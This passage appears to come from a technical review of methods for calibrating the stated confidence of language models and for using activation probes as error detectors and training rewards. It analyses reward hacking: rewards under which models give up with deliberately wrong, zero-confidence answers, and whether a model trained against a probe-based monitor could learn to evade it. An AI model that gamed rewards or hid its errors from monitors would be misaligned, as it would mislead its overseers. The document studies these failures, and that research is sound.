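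The near-zero cosine is good evidence that stated confidence doesn't simply copy the accuracy signal. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. The result also depended on the method of measurement. With directions based on the difference between high and low groups, the cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the cause is unclear.

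They also corrected stated confidence without training the model. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target and pushed the activations along the confidence direction until the model stated roughly that number. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the direction affects the confidence the model states, but the method isn't very practical. It averaged 50 confidence ratings for each question, and anyone who has the probe could report its prediction directly.

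Miao and Ungar measured activations before the model answered, while Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured them just after the answer in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and stated its confidence. In a separate step, the researchers showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, its earlier stated confidence predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 which ones it would reject. The answer's token probabilities were no better than chance, at 0.48, while a probe of the activations at the line break after the answer reached 0.96.

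The line break comes before the request to check the answer, so the activations there already contain much of the later verdict. These activations also help produce the verdict. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the model's internal copy of the answer, the model could no longer detect errors, and restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. The probe's score correlated with stated confidence at 0.60, which suggests that the stated number reflects some of this information but leaves out much of it. But the 0.96 figure measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, and that verdict missed two thirds of the errors, so even a model that reported this signal perfectly would miss many errors.

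In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a reasoning model's activations between its chain of thought and its answer. They replaced the confidence numbers in the model's own responses with the probe's scores, then trained the base version of the model on the edited responses. For example, where the model had wrongly named York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, the edit lowered its stated confidence from 85 to 66. For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on three other datasets.

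The researchers also tried labels based on how often the model's samples were right. These labels estimated accuracy better than the probe's scores did, but training on them produced a less calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that such labels vary in ways the activations don't reflect, so the model can only memorize them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* gave a similar explanation for the advantage of its internal filter.

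The probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. Labeling all answers to a question with their average probe score lowered ECE on the other datasets slightly further, to 0.099. A user who gets two conflicting answers to the same question will therefore probably learn little from the difference in their stated confidence.

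## Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together

*Rewarding Doubt* used RL to adjust only the stated confidence, so the model couldn't earn more reward by changing its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains both the answer and the confidence under one reward. This saves a separate training stage, but if accurate confidence counts for too much, the model can earn more reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

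### The reward

The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), as in the Brier score. The reward is therefore $1-(1-c)^2 = 2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 10%, these values are 0.19 and −0.01.

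If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p(2c - c^2) - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$ and negative otherwise. The model therefore earns the most, $p^2$, by stating $c = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, with an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, the model earns 0.49 on average if it states 70% and 0.45 if it states 90%. With an answer that has a 40% chance, it could earn at most 0.16 on average.

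The RLCR reward is also related to the abstention rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence $c$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and gains $1-t$ if the answer is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) includes a proof of this link. RLCR therefore in effect trains a model for users whose tolerance for error is unknown.

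### RLCR against correctness-only RL

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions. The first had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The second set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They trained the model using GRPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

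For comparison, they trained the same base model on correctness alone and then asked it for its confidence. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether that model's answers were right. "Unfamiliar" below is the average over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

| Trained on | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
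|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
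| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point and made the stated confidence far more useful. The classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA and ranked maths answers better (0.78 against 0.67), so it is a good alternative when running a second model is practical. RLCR was more clearly better on unfamiliar questions, where the classifier's AUROC was below 0.6 in both cases.

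Results on unfamiliar questions varied a lot around the averages. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.30, against 0.09 for correctness-only RL. Both models answered about 91% of the questions correctly, so the correctness-only model looked calibrated just because it was almost always highly confident. Its AUROC was only 0.50, while RLCR's was 0.73. The 2.3-point gain in average accuracy comes almost entirely from two maths datasets. On one of them, MATH-500, correctness-only training lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 38.6%, while RLCR lowered it only to 45.4%.

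When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both trained models named the wrong person, but the correctness-only model stated 100% confidence and the RLCR model 25%. The RLCR model was still overconfident on questions like this. Across SimpleQA, it answered 12% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.34, compared with 0.88 for the correctness-only model.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they told the correctness-only model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

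To try to get more specific analyses, they also trained a maths version on 500 example analyses before RL. Its AUROC was 0.78, as good as the classifier's, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The results were similar but weaker on Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), extended RLCR to several answers per question, each with its own confidence. In its single-answer baselines, also on Qwen3-8B, RLCR's accuracy on medical diagnosis was 55%, compared with 50% for correctness-only RL. RLCR scored slightly lower on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs (17% against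 19%) and on programming tasks (27% against 29%). None of these results suggests that RLCR greatly reduces accuracy.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The safety of the RLCR reward depends on the weight of the Brier term. If the model honestly states $c = p$, the average squared gap is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Counting the Brier term twice therefore changes the best average reward from $p^2$ to

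$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. The model has another option, which is to write "Unknown" or any other answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence. This earns exactly 0, because the confidence matches the outcome perfectly. For a question with $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt earns 0.09 under the original reward, so trying is better than giving up. Under the doubled Brier term, it earns −0.12, so giving up is better.

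The table shows the best average reward an honest attempt can earn under each of four reward functions. Where the figure is negative, a deliberately wrong answer earns more.

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
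| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let a right answer earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$, where both functions are smooth. The model then has no incentive to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose if and only if

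$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} = h(c), \qquad h(c) \le 0, \qquad f(0) \ge g(0)$$

The first condition makes the slope of the average reward equal to $(c-p)\,h(c)$, which is zero at the honest confidence, $c = p$. The second makes that point a maximum. (If $h(c)$ is strictly negative, it is the only maximum. Correctness-only RL has $h(c) = 0$, so it gives no reason to prefer one confidence over another.)

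The third condition preserves the incentive to answer correctly. When the first condition holds, the highest average reward rises with the chance of being right at a rate of $f(c) - g(c)$, the extra reward for a right answer at that confidence. The second condition ensures that this gap never shrinks as $c$ grows, so checking it at $c = 0$ is enough. For RLCR the gap is $2c$, which is 0 at $c = 0$ and positive above it. If the Brier term has weight $k$, the gap at $c = 0$ is $1 - k$, so RLCR's weight of 1 is the largest that keeps the gap from going negative.

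The logarithmic score fails the third condition at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. But Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that a small weight is safe in practice if the model can't state a confidence of exactly zero. If the model states its confidence in whole percentages, which are then mapped to values slightly inside the range from 0 to 1, a weight of about 0.19 is low enough.

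### What happened under faulty rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward and compared accuracy by difficulty. They removed two random paragraphs from each HotpotQA question, which made a question harder if its answer depended on them. DeepMath and Big-Math are sets of maths problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: hard | Big-Math: hard |
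|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with correctness-only training, training with the doubled Brier term led to 16% fewer right answers on easy HotpotQA questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since a model gains most from giving up on the questions it is least likely to get right. A developer could easily miss it, because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model gives up on hard questions. Training with the log score at the small weight of 0.19 left accuracy on hard questions at 20.9%.

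With no reward for correctness, the model stopped answering properly on every dataset. Damani and colleagues saw the same when they used RL to train a model on the Brier term alone. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0. Kalai and colleagues had described such a model as a hypothetical case.

The theory predicts when a model has an incentive to give up, but not when it will act on that incentive. On hard Big-Math problems, the model was right less than a third of the time, so the doubled Brier term should have given it an incentive to give up, yet accuracy barely changed. Damani and colleagues got mixed results with the log score. On a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On HotpotQA it kept trying, and its accuracy was 59.5%. RL can only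 reinforce behaviour that the model produces, so some models may never discover that giving up brings a higher reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave the question open.

A reward can satisfy all three conditions and still lower accuracy. One tested reward, which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. The conditions remove any incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but training can fail for other reasons.

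### The argument that accuracy and calibration conflict

RLCR's proof concerns the best possible model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, March 2026) examines the direction in which training moves an overconfident model. The gradient of an objective is the direction of change to the weights that improves it fastest. The gradients of two objectives conflict when a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse.

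For a single question, let $A$ be the share of a model's sampled responses that are right and $C$ their average confidence. The calibration objective is to minimize a loss $\ell(C, A)$ that grows as $C$ moves away from $A$. Ma and colleagues derive the following for the overlap between the two gradients:

$$\langle \nabla J_{acc},\, \nabla J_{cal} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, c)$$

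If the model is overconfident, raising $C$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive too. The overlap is then negative, so training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Training for accuracy raises average confidence because it makes the right, more confident responses more common, while training for calibration pushes average confidence down.

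Both assumptions are realistic, but the proof also treats $A$ as a fixed target, although accuracy training raises it. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% without changing how confidence depends on correctness, average confidence rises to 85% and the excess falls to 35 points. Accuracy training has improved calibration. For a squared loss, restoring the missing term gives

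$$\langle \nabla J_{acc},\, \nabla J_{cal} \rangle = 2(C - A)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{Cov}(z, c)\bigr]$$

Because $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance. The overlap is therefore never negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

The proof also doesn't describe RLCR's reward, which compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. At a given confidence $c$, the Brier term is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one by $2c - 1$, so on its own it favours right answers above 50% confidence and wrong answers below 50%. The correctness term adds 1 to this difference, giving the $2c$ found earlier.

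Interference is still possible in practice. These formulas all assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. RL also estimates each gradient from a handful of samples. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether joint training reduces accuracy.

### Separate rewards for separate parts of the response

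Ma and colleagues propose DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), in which one model still writes both the answer and the confidence. The reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer, and a second reward trains only the confidence that follows. As in Rewarding Doubt, the model can't increase its confidence reward by changing its answer, but DCPO also improves accuracy in the same training run.

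The confidence reward is $-|c - T|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The target $T$ is halfway between the outcome of the response (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. If four of the eight are right, the target is 0.75 for each right response and 0.25 for each wrong one. Including the group's share makes the target steadier than using a single outcome alone.

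However, Tan, Lin and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to a question are right and it can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for the right answers and 0.35 for the wrong ones, and a model that always states the same confidence does best by stating 0.85 rather than 0.70. The reward favours exaggeration in such cases, although a model that can recognize its own errors would be less affected.

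Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested it on five sets of harder or easier competition-style problems:

| Version | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate training of the two parts | 57.3% | 0.258 |

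DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only RL and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The last row is the best evidence for separation, since both DCPO versions used the same kind of calibration target. On three programming tests, average accuracy was 51.4% for correctness-only RL, 48.2% for RLCR and 51.5% for DCPO. On Qwen3-14B, RLCR's average over the five maths sets was again more than 4 points below the averages of the other two methods.

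RLCR's accuracy loss looks smaller when the correctness-only model also states its confidence. Just asking for that confidence lowered the model's accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's. But DCPO also stated its confidence and had no such loss. The size of the gap between RLCR and DCPO is uncertain, because some test sets are tiny. On MATH-500, both scored 90.2%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a school maths competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%, a difference of fewer than three problems on average.

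In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (September 2026), Ni, Bi and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B. They compared them with a model trained only for correctness, with a small separate network estimating its confidence. RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate than that model, and DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate. Separate rewards therefore seem to reduce the loss of accuracy without removing it, perhaps because the answer and the confidence still depend on the same weights. This time RLCR was also better calibrated than DCPO, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.139. Ni and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may have spent less effort tuning these two.

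### Why the measured costs differ

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the training tasks in tests by Damani and colleagues, by at most about 2 points in those by Tan, Lin and colleagues, by about 4 in those by Ma and colleagues, and by about 10 in those by Ni and colleagues. The first two groups trained different models on different questions from the last two, so many things could explain the difference in accuracy loss, including two that follow from the method itself.

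For each group of answers to the same question, GRPO subtracts the average reward, and its standard form then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all the answers in a group are wrong, with stated confidences from 80% to 90%. Correctness-only RL learns nothing from this group because every reward is the same. Under RLCR, the rewards range from −0.64 at 80% confidence to −0.81 at 90%, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes these differences count as much as those between right and wrong answers in other groups. RLCR applies the normalized reward to the whole response, so it also reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lower confidence.

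Damani et al. and Tan, Lin et al. left out this division and found small drawbacks, while the other two groups, whose equations include it, found larger ones. This is only a correlation across four studies, but it would be easy to test whether the division causes the difference.

The other possible cause is that RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Under correctness-only RL, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average reward. Under RLCR, if the model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right, the same improvement adds only $0.2^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.03$, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, in which RLCR matched DCPO on MATH-500 but fell behind on the AIME. It fits less well with the HotpotQA results of Tan, Lin and colleagues, where RLCR lost only 0.7 points on the hard questions.

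Calibration doesn't always improve either. Xi and colleagues tried an RLCR-style reward on Qwen3-14B, and after 437 training steps the model's average stated confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. They describe these runs as lightly tuned. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that RLCR's confidences on maths problems clustered near the top of the range, and that its low ECE on familiar tasks did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

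The starting model may matter, because RL learns only from confidence values that the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains. Damani and colleagues began RLCR from a base model. When they started from a model that had finished correctness-only RL and trained only its analysis and confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other, or that correctness-only RL had left the model with too little variety in its outputs. Training only the confidence of the base model could help separate these explanations, but they did not report such a run.

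## Using an error detector as the training reward

RL for accurate confidence, as in RLCR, requires knowing whether each training answer was right. Answers are easy to check for trivia and maths, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking each by web search is slow and expensive. A probe on the model's activations can estimate whether a claim is false much more cheaply. If its estimates are good enough, they can serve as the reward, much as FactTune used confidence from repeated sampling to choose its training pairs.

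Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, tried this in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned open model from Google. The trained model left 58% fewer uncorrected false claims than the original model when the detector was running, and 10% fewer when it was not.

### What activations reveal about errors

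The method assumes that a model's activations contain evidence about truth that its text doesn't show. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) provided some of the early support for this. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that a probe works best on the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on those words had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response. They also sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

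On a new task, these probes rarely beat simple token probabilities unless the task needed skills similar to those in the training task. A probe for long answers should therefore be trained on long answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had Claude Sonnet 4 look up the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to predict its verdicts. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 verdicts. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Prasad and colleagues used the same set of prompts, called LongFact++.

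*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) disputes that such probes detect truth. It argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. A model may also draw on learned associations when it is wrong, for example by saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 for these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. These errors made up 16% of the total but were more common for well-known subjects. A reward based on a probe would probably do little to correct them.

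### From a flagged claim to a reward

The pipeline has four steps:

1. The model writes a long answer, and a localization probe marks the factual claims in it.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
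4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates whether the passage dealt with the error. The reward is based on this estimate.

In one answer, the trained model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times. After the detector flagged this, the model added "actually, let me check that" and gave the right number, seven.

All four probes learned from verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts up to four times each, and Gemini extracted some 5 million claims and checked them by web search. It labeled 65% supported and 23% false, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then responded to each false claim, and Gemini graded its corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and the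 other three had 0.88.

During RL, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and training favoured those with higher rewards. If $p$ is the relevant probe's estimate that a response succeeded, the basic rewards are

$$r_{correct} = \text{clip}(p), \qquad r_{retract} = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p - \lambda)$$

where "clip" keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. With $\lambda = 0$, a retraction earns at most 0.62, so a correction pays better than the best retraction only if its estimated chance of success is above 62%. The value of $\lambda$ rises when more than 40% of responses are retractions, which makes retracting less attractive. The original Gemma also checked the wording. Vague responses earned 0 and illegible ones −0.2.

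The model learned the easier option first. The table shows how it handled claims that the detector had correctly flagged, averaged over three training runs:

| Training steps | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 53% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 52% |

Total success was no higher after 360 training steps than after 60, but far more of it came from supplying the right fact. False claims in the long answers began to fall only after step 60, so learning to retract claims did not by itself make the model more accurate.

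Prasad and colleagues ran each response through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to that copy's activations, so the model in training could affect its reward only through the text it wrote. If the probes had read the activations of the model in training, it might have increased its reward by changing them without improving its text. Even with the frozen copy, the model could have found wording that the probes scored too highly, which is one reason for the additional checks. A penalty for drifting from a reference model also discouraged strange text. However, the researchers replaced the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so drift could accumulate.

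Only the responses in step 3 were rewarded, so the long answers improved as a side effect of learning to correct errors.

### Where the 58% comes from

The test used 999 new prompts about people, medicine, law and academic citations. In some runs, each correction or retraction went into the answer directly after the flagged claim, and the model continued writing from there. In other runs, it stayed separate from the answer, which didn't change. The following results are calculated from the published counts. The last four columns are percentages of the original model's false claims.

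| Version | False claims per answer | Reduction from the trained model alone | From corrections placed in the text | From the corrections themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Original model, detector, corrections in text | 13.0 | – | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Trained model, detector, corrections separate | 15.8 | 10 | – | 21 | 31 |
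| Trained model, detector, corrections in text | 9.7 | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| Same, best of 32 corrections | 9.6 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

"Corrections placed in the text" means the drop in other false claims when the model can see its earlier corrections. "The corrections themselves" means the false claims the model fixed or retracted, minus the true claims it wrongly changed.

Without the detector, the trained model gives only the 10% reduction. The other 48 points require probes that read activations while the model writes. Adding the detector to the original model, without RL, gave a reduction of about 31%. Training and detection together give 57% even with a single attempt at each correction, which is more than the 41% sum of their separate reductions. The combination does better because the trained model is much better at responding to a flag.

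The largest part of the reduction is the hardest to explain, because a correction may stop later claims from building on an error or may make the model more cautious in general. The original model properly fixed or retracted only 21% of the claims that the detector had correctly flagged, yet placing its responses in the text still cut false claims by 26%. This suggests that the interruption itself causes much of the reduction, even when the correction is poor. Inserting similar passages at random points would help test this.

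Users also have to read an answer that states a false claim and then takes it back. Retractions count as successes in the 58%, even though they leave the user without the right fact. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction derailed the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model retracted its claims, said it didn't know of the case, and then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

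Training also made the model too ready to accept the detector's verdict. When the detector wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model kept the claim 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. This happened because the model got no reward for keeping a claim, and the reward probes had been trained only on responses to false claims. As a result, the trained model wrongly corrected or retracted about one true claim per answer.

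### Claims, benchmarks and costs

The trained model improved while making almost as many claims as before, with an average of 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. With corrections in the text, the number fell 7% to 59.1, while false claims fell by 45%. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 508 of 999 comparisons, so their general quality seems to have stayed the same.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The test has about 14,000 questions, so this is probably a small but real loss. The maths scores are less informative because the researchers' setup may have marked many correct answers wrong. They measured 23.3% for the original model on the MATH benchmark, whereas Google reports 83.8%.

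Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the reward with probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, while Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire's project page, *Features as Rewards*, gives a cost of only about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for the rewards alone.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of the probes' training labels. Gemini checked 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At the same $35 per thousand searches, with one search per request, this would cost around $58,000. Including that cost, the probes would be roughly six times cheaper than Gemini for a single training run, instead of 90 times. The advantage would grow if the developers reused the probes for more runs.

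Using the model's own written opinion of its corrections as the reward would take even fewer resources, but it worked less well than the probes. The researchers took 256 responses by the original model to each flagged claim and selected one using either the correction and retraction probes or Gemma's written ratings. The selected response succeeded 34% of the time with the probes and 22% with the ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on such ratings made the model hallucinate more. The probes had also learned from hundreds of thousands of Gemini's verdicts, so their advantage doesn't come only from hidden knowledge in the activations. A fairer comparison would train a text-based judge on the same verdicts.

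### Whether the detector still works

A model trained against an error detector may learn to satisfy the detector without becoming more truthful. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a correctness probe as the reward for a very small model, and the model's arithmetic accuracy fell by 25 points. Whether the Gemma experiment is evidence against this worry depends on which probes the model was trained against.

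The localization and classification probes, which together form the monitor, only selected claims for the model to reconsider. Training never rewarded the model for lowering their scores. The monitor ran on the trained model's own activations at test time, with these results:

| Version | Share of flags that were right (precision) | Share of false claims caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, corrections separate | 0.90 | 0.62 |
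| Trained model, corrections separate | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Original model, corrections in text | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Trained model, corrections in text | 0.85 | 0.56 |

The figures for the original model are estimates from the published counts. Training alone hardly affected the monitor, even though the researchers did not retrain the probes. This result is clearer than the mixed ones Hu and colleagues found for probes after fine-tuning. Recall fell noticeably only when the trained model's corrections were in the text.

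Recall fell because the number of caught errors fell faster than the number of missed ones, so the remaining errors are harder to detect on average. Caught errors fell from 10.9 per answer for the original model to 9.6 for the trained one, and to 5.4 with corrections in the text. Missed errors fell from 6.6 to 6.2 and then to 4.2. They should have risen if the model were hiding errors from the monitor, which would be worrying. The remaining errors may include many of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, but the study didn't classify errors this way.

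Training did optimize against the correction and retraction probes. The best evidence that the model didn't simply learn to evade them is the increase in successful responses from 17% to 52%, because Gemini graded these with web search. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes. If the model had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, the resulting responses would have counted as successes. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand across both the fact-checking and the grading, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

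Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained model's activations. They sampled 32 responses per flagged claim, took the most common action, and chose the response with the highest probe score. The chosen response succeeded 55% of the time, whether the probes ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's, so an operator doesn't have to run both models.

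Equal results on both sets of activations are weak evidence that the probes are as informative as before. A single response by the trained model already succeeded 52% of the time, and choosing among 32 added only 3 points. For the original model, the same procedure raised success from 17% to 31%. After training, the responses may have become more alike, leaving the probes less to choose between, or the remaining failures may have been the kind that the probes overrate. The equal results don't distinguish between these explanations.

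Goodfire trained one model for 360 steps with the reward read from a frozen copy of it. The model improved, as judged by Gemini, and its monitor stayed largely intact. The researchers acknowledge that further optimization could change this. They conclude that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but the experiment doesn't compare the two, because the frozen copy gave the model no reward for changing its representations.

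They did not report whether semantic entropy, P(True) or stated confidence still worked after training. The reward did not use these detectors, so they would provide a more independent check. A harder test would be to reward the long answers themselves for low monitor scores, then have people count the false claims the monitor missed.

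## Training a separate report on the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI published a way to train a model to report on its own answers. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions and where it was uncertain. The method rewards the answer and the confession separately, whereas RLCR rewards the answer and the stated confidence together. OpenAI tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model.

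### Two outputs with two rewards

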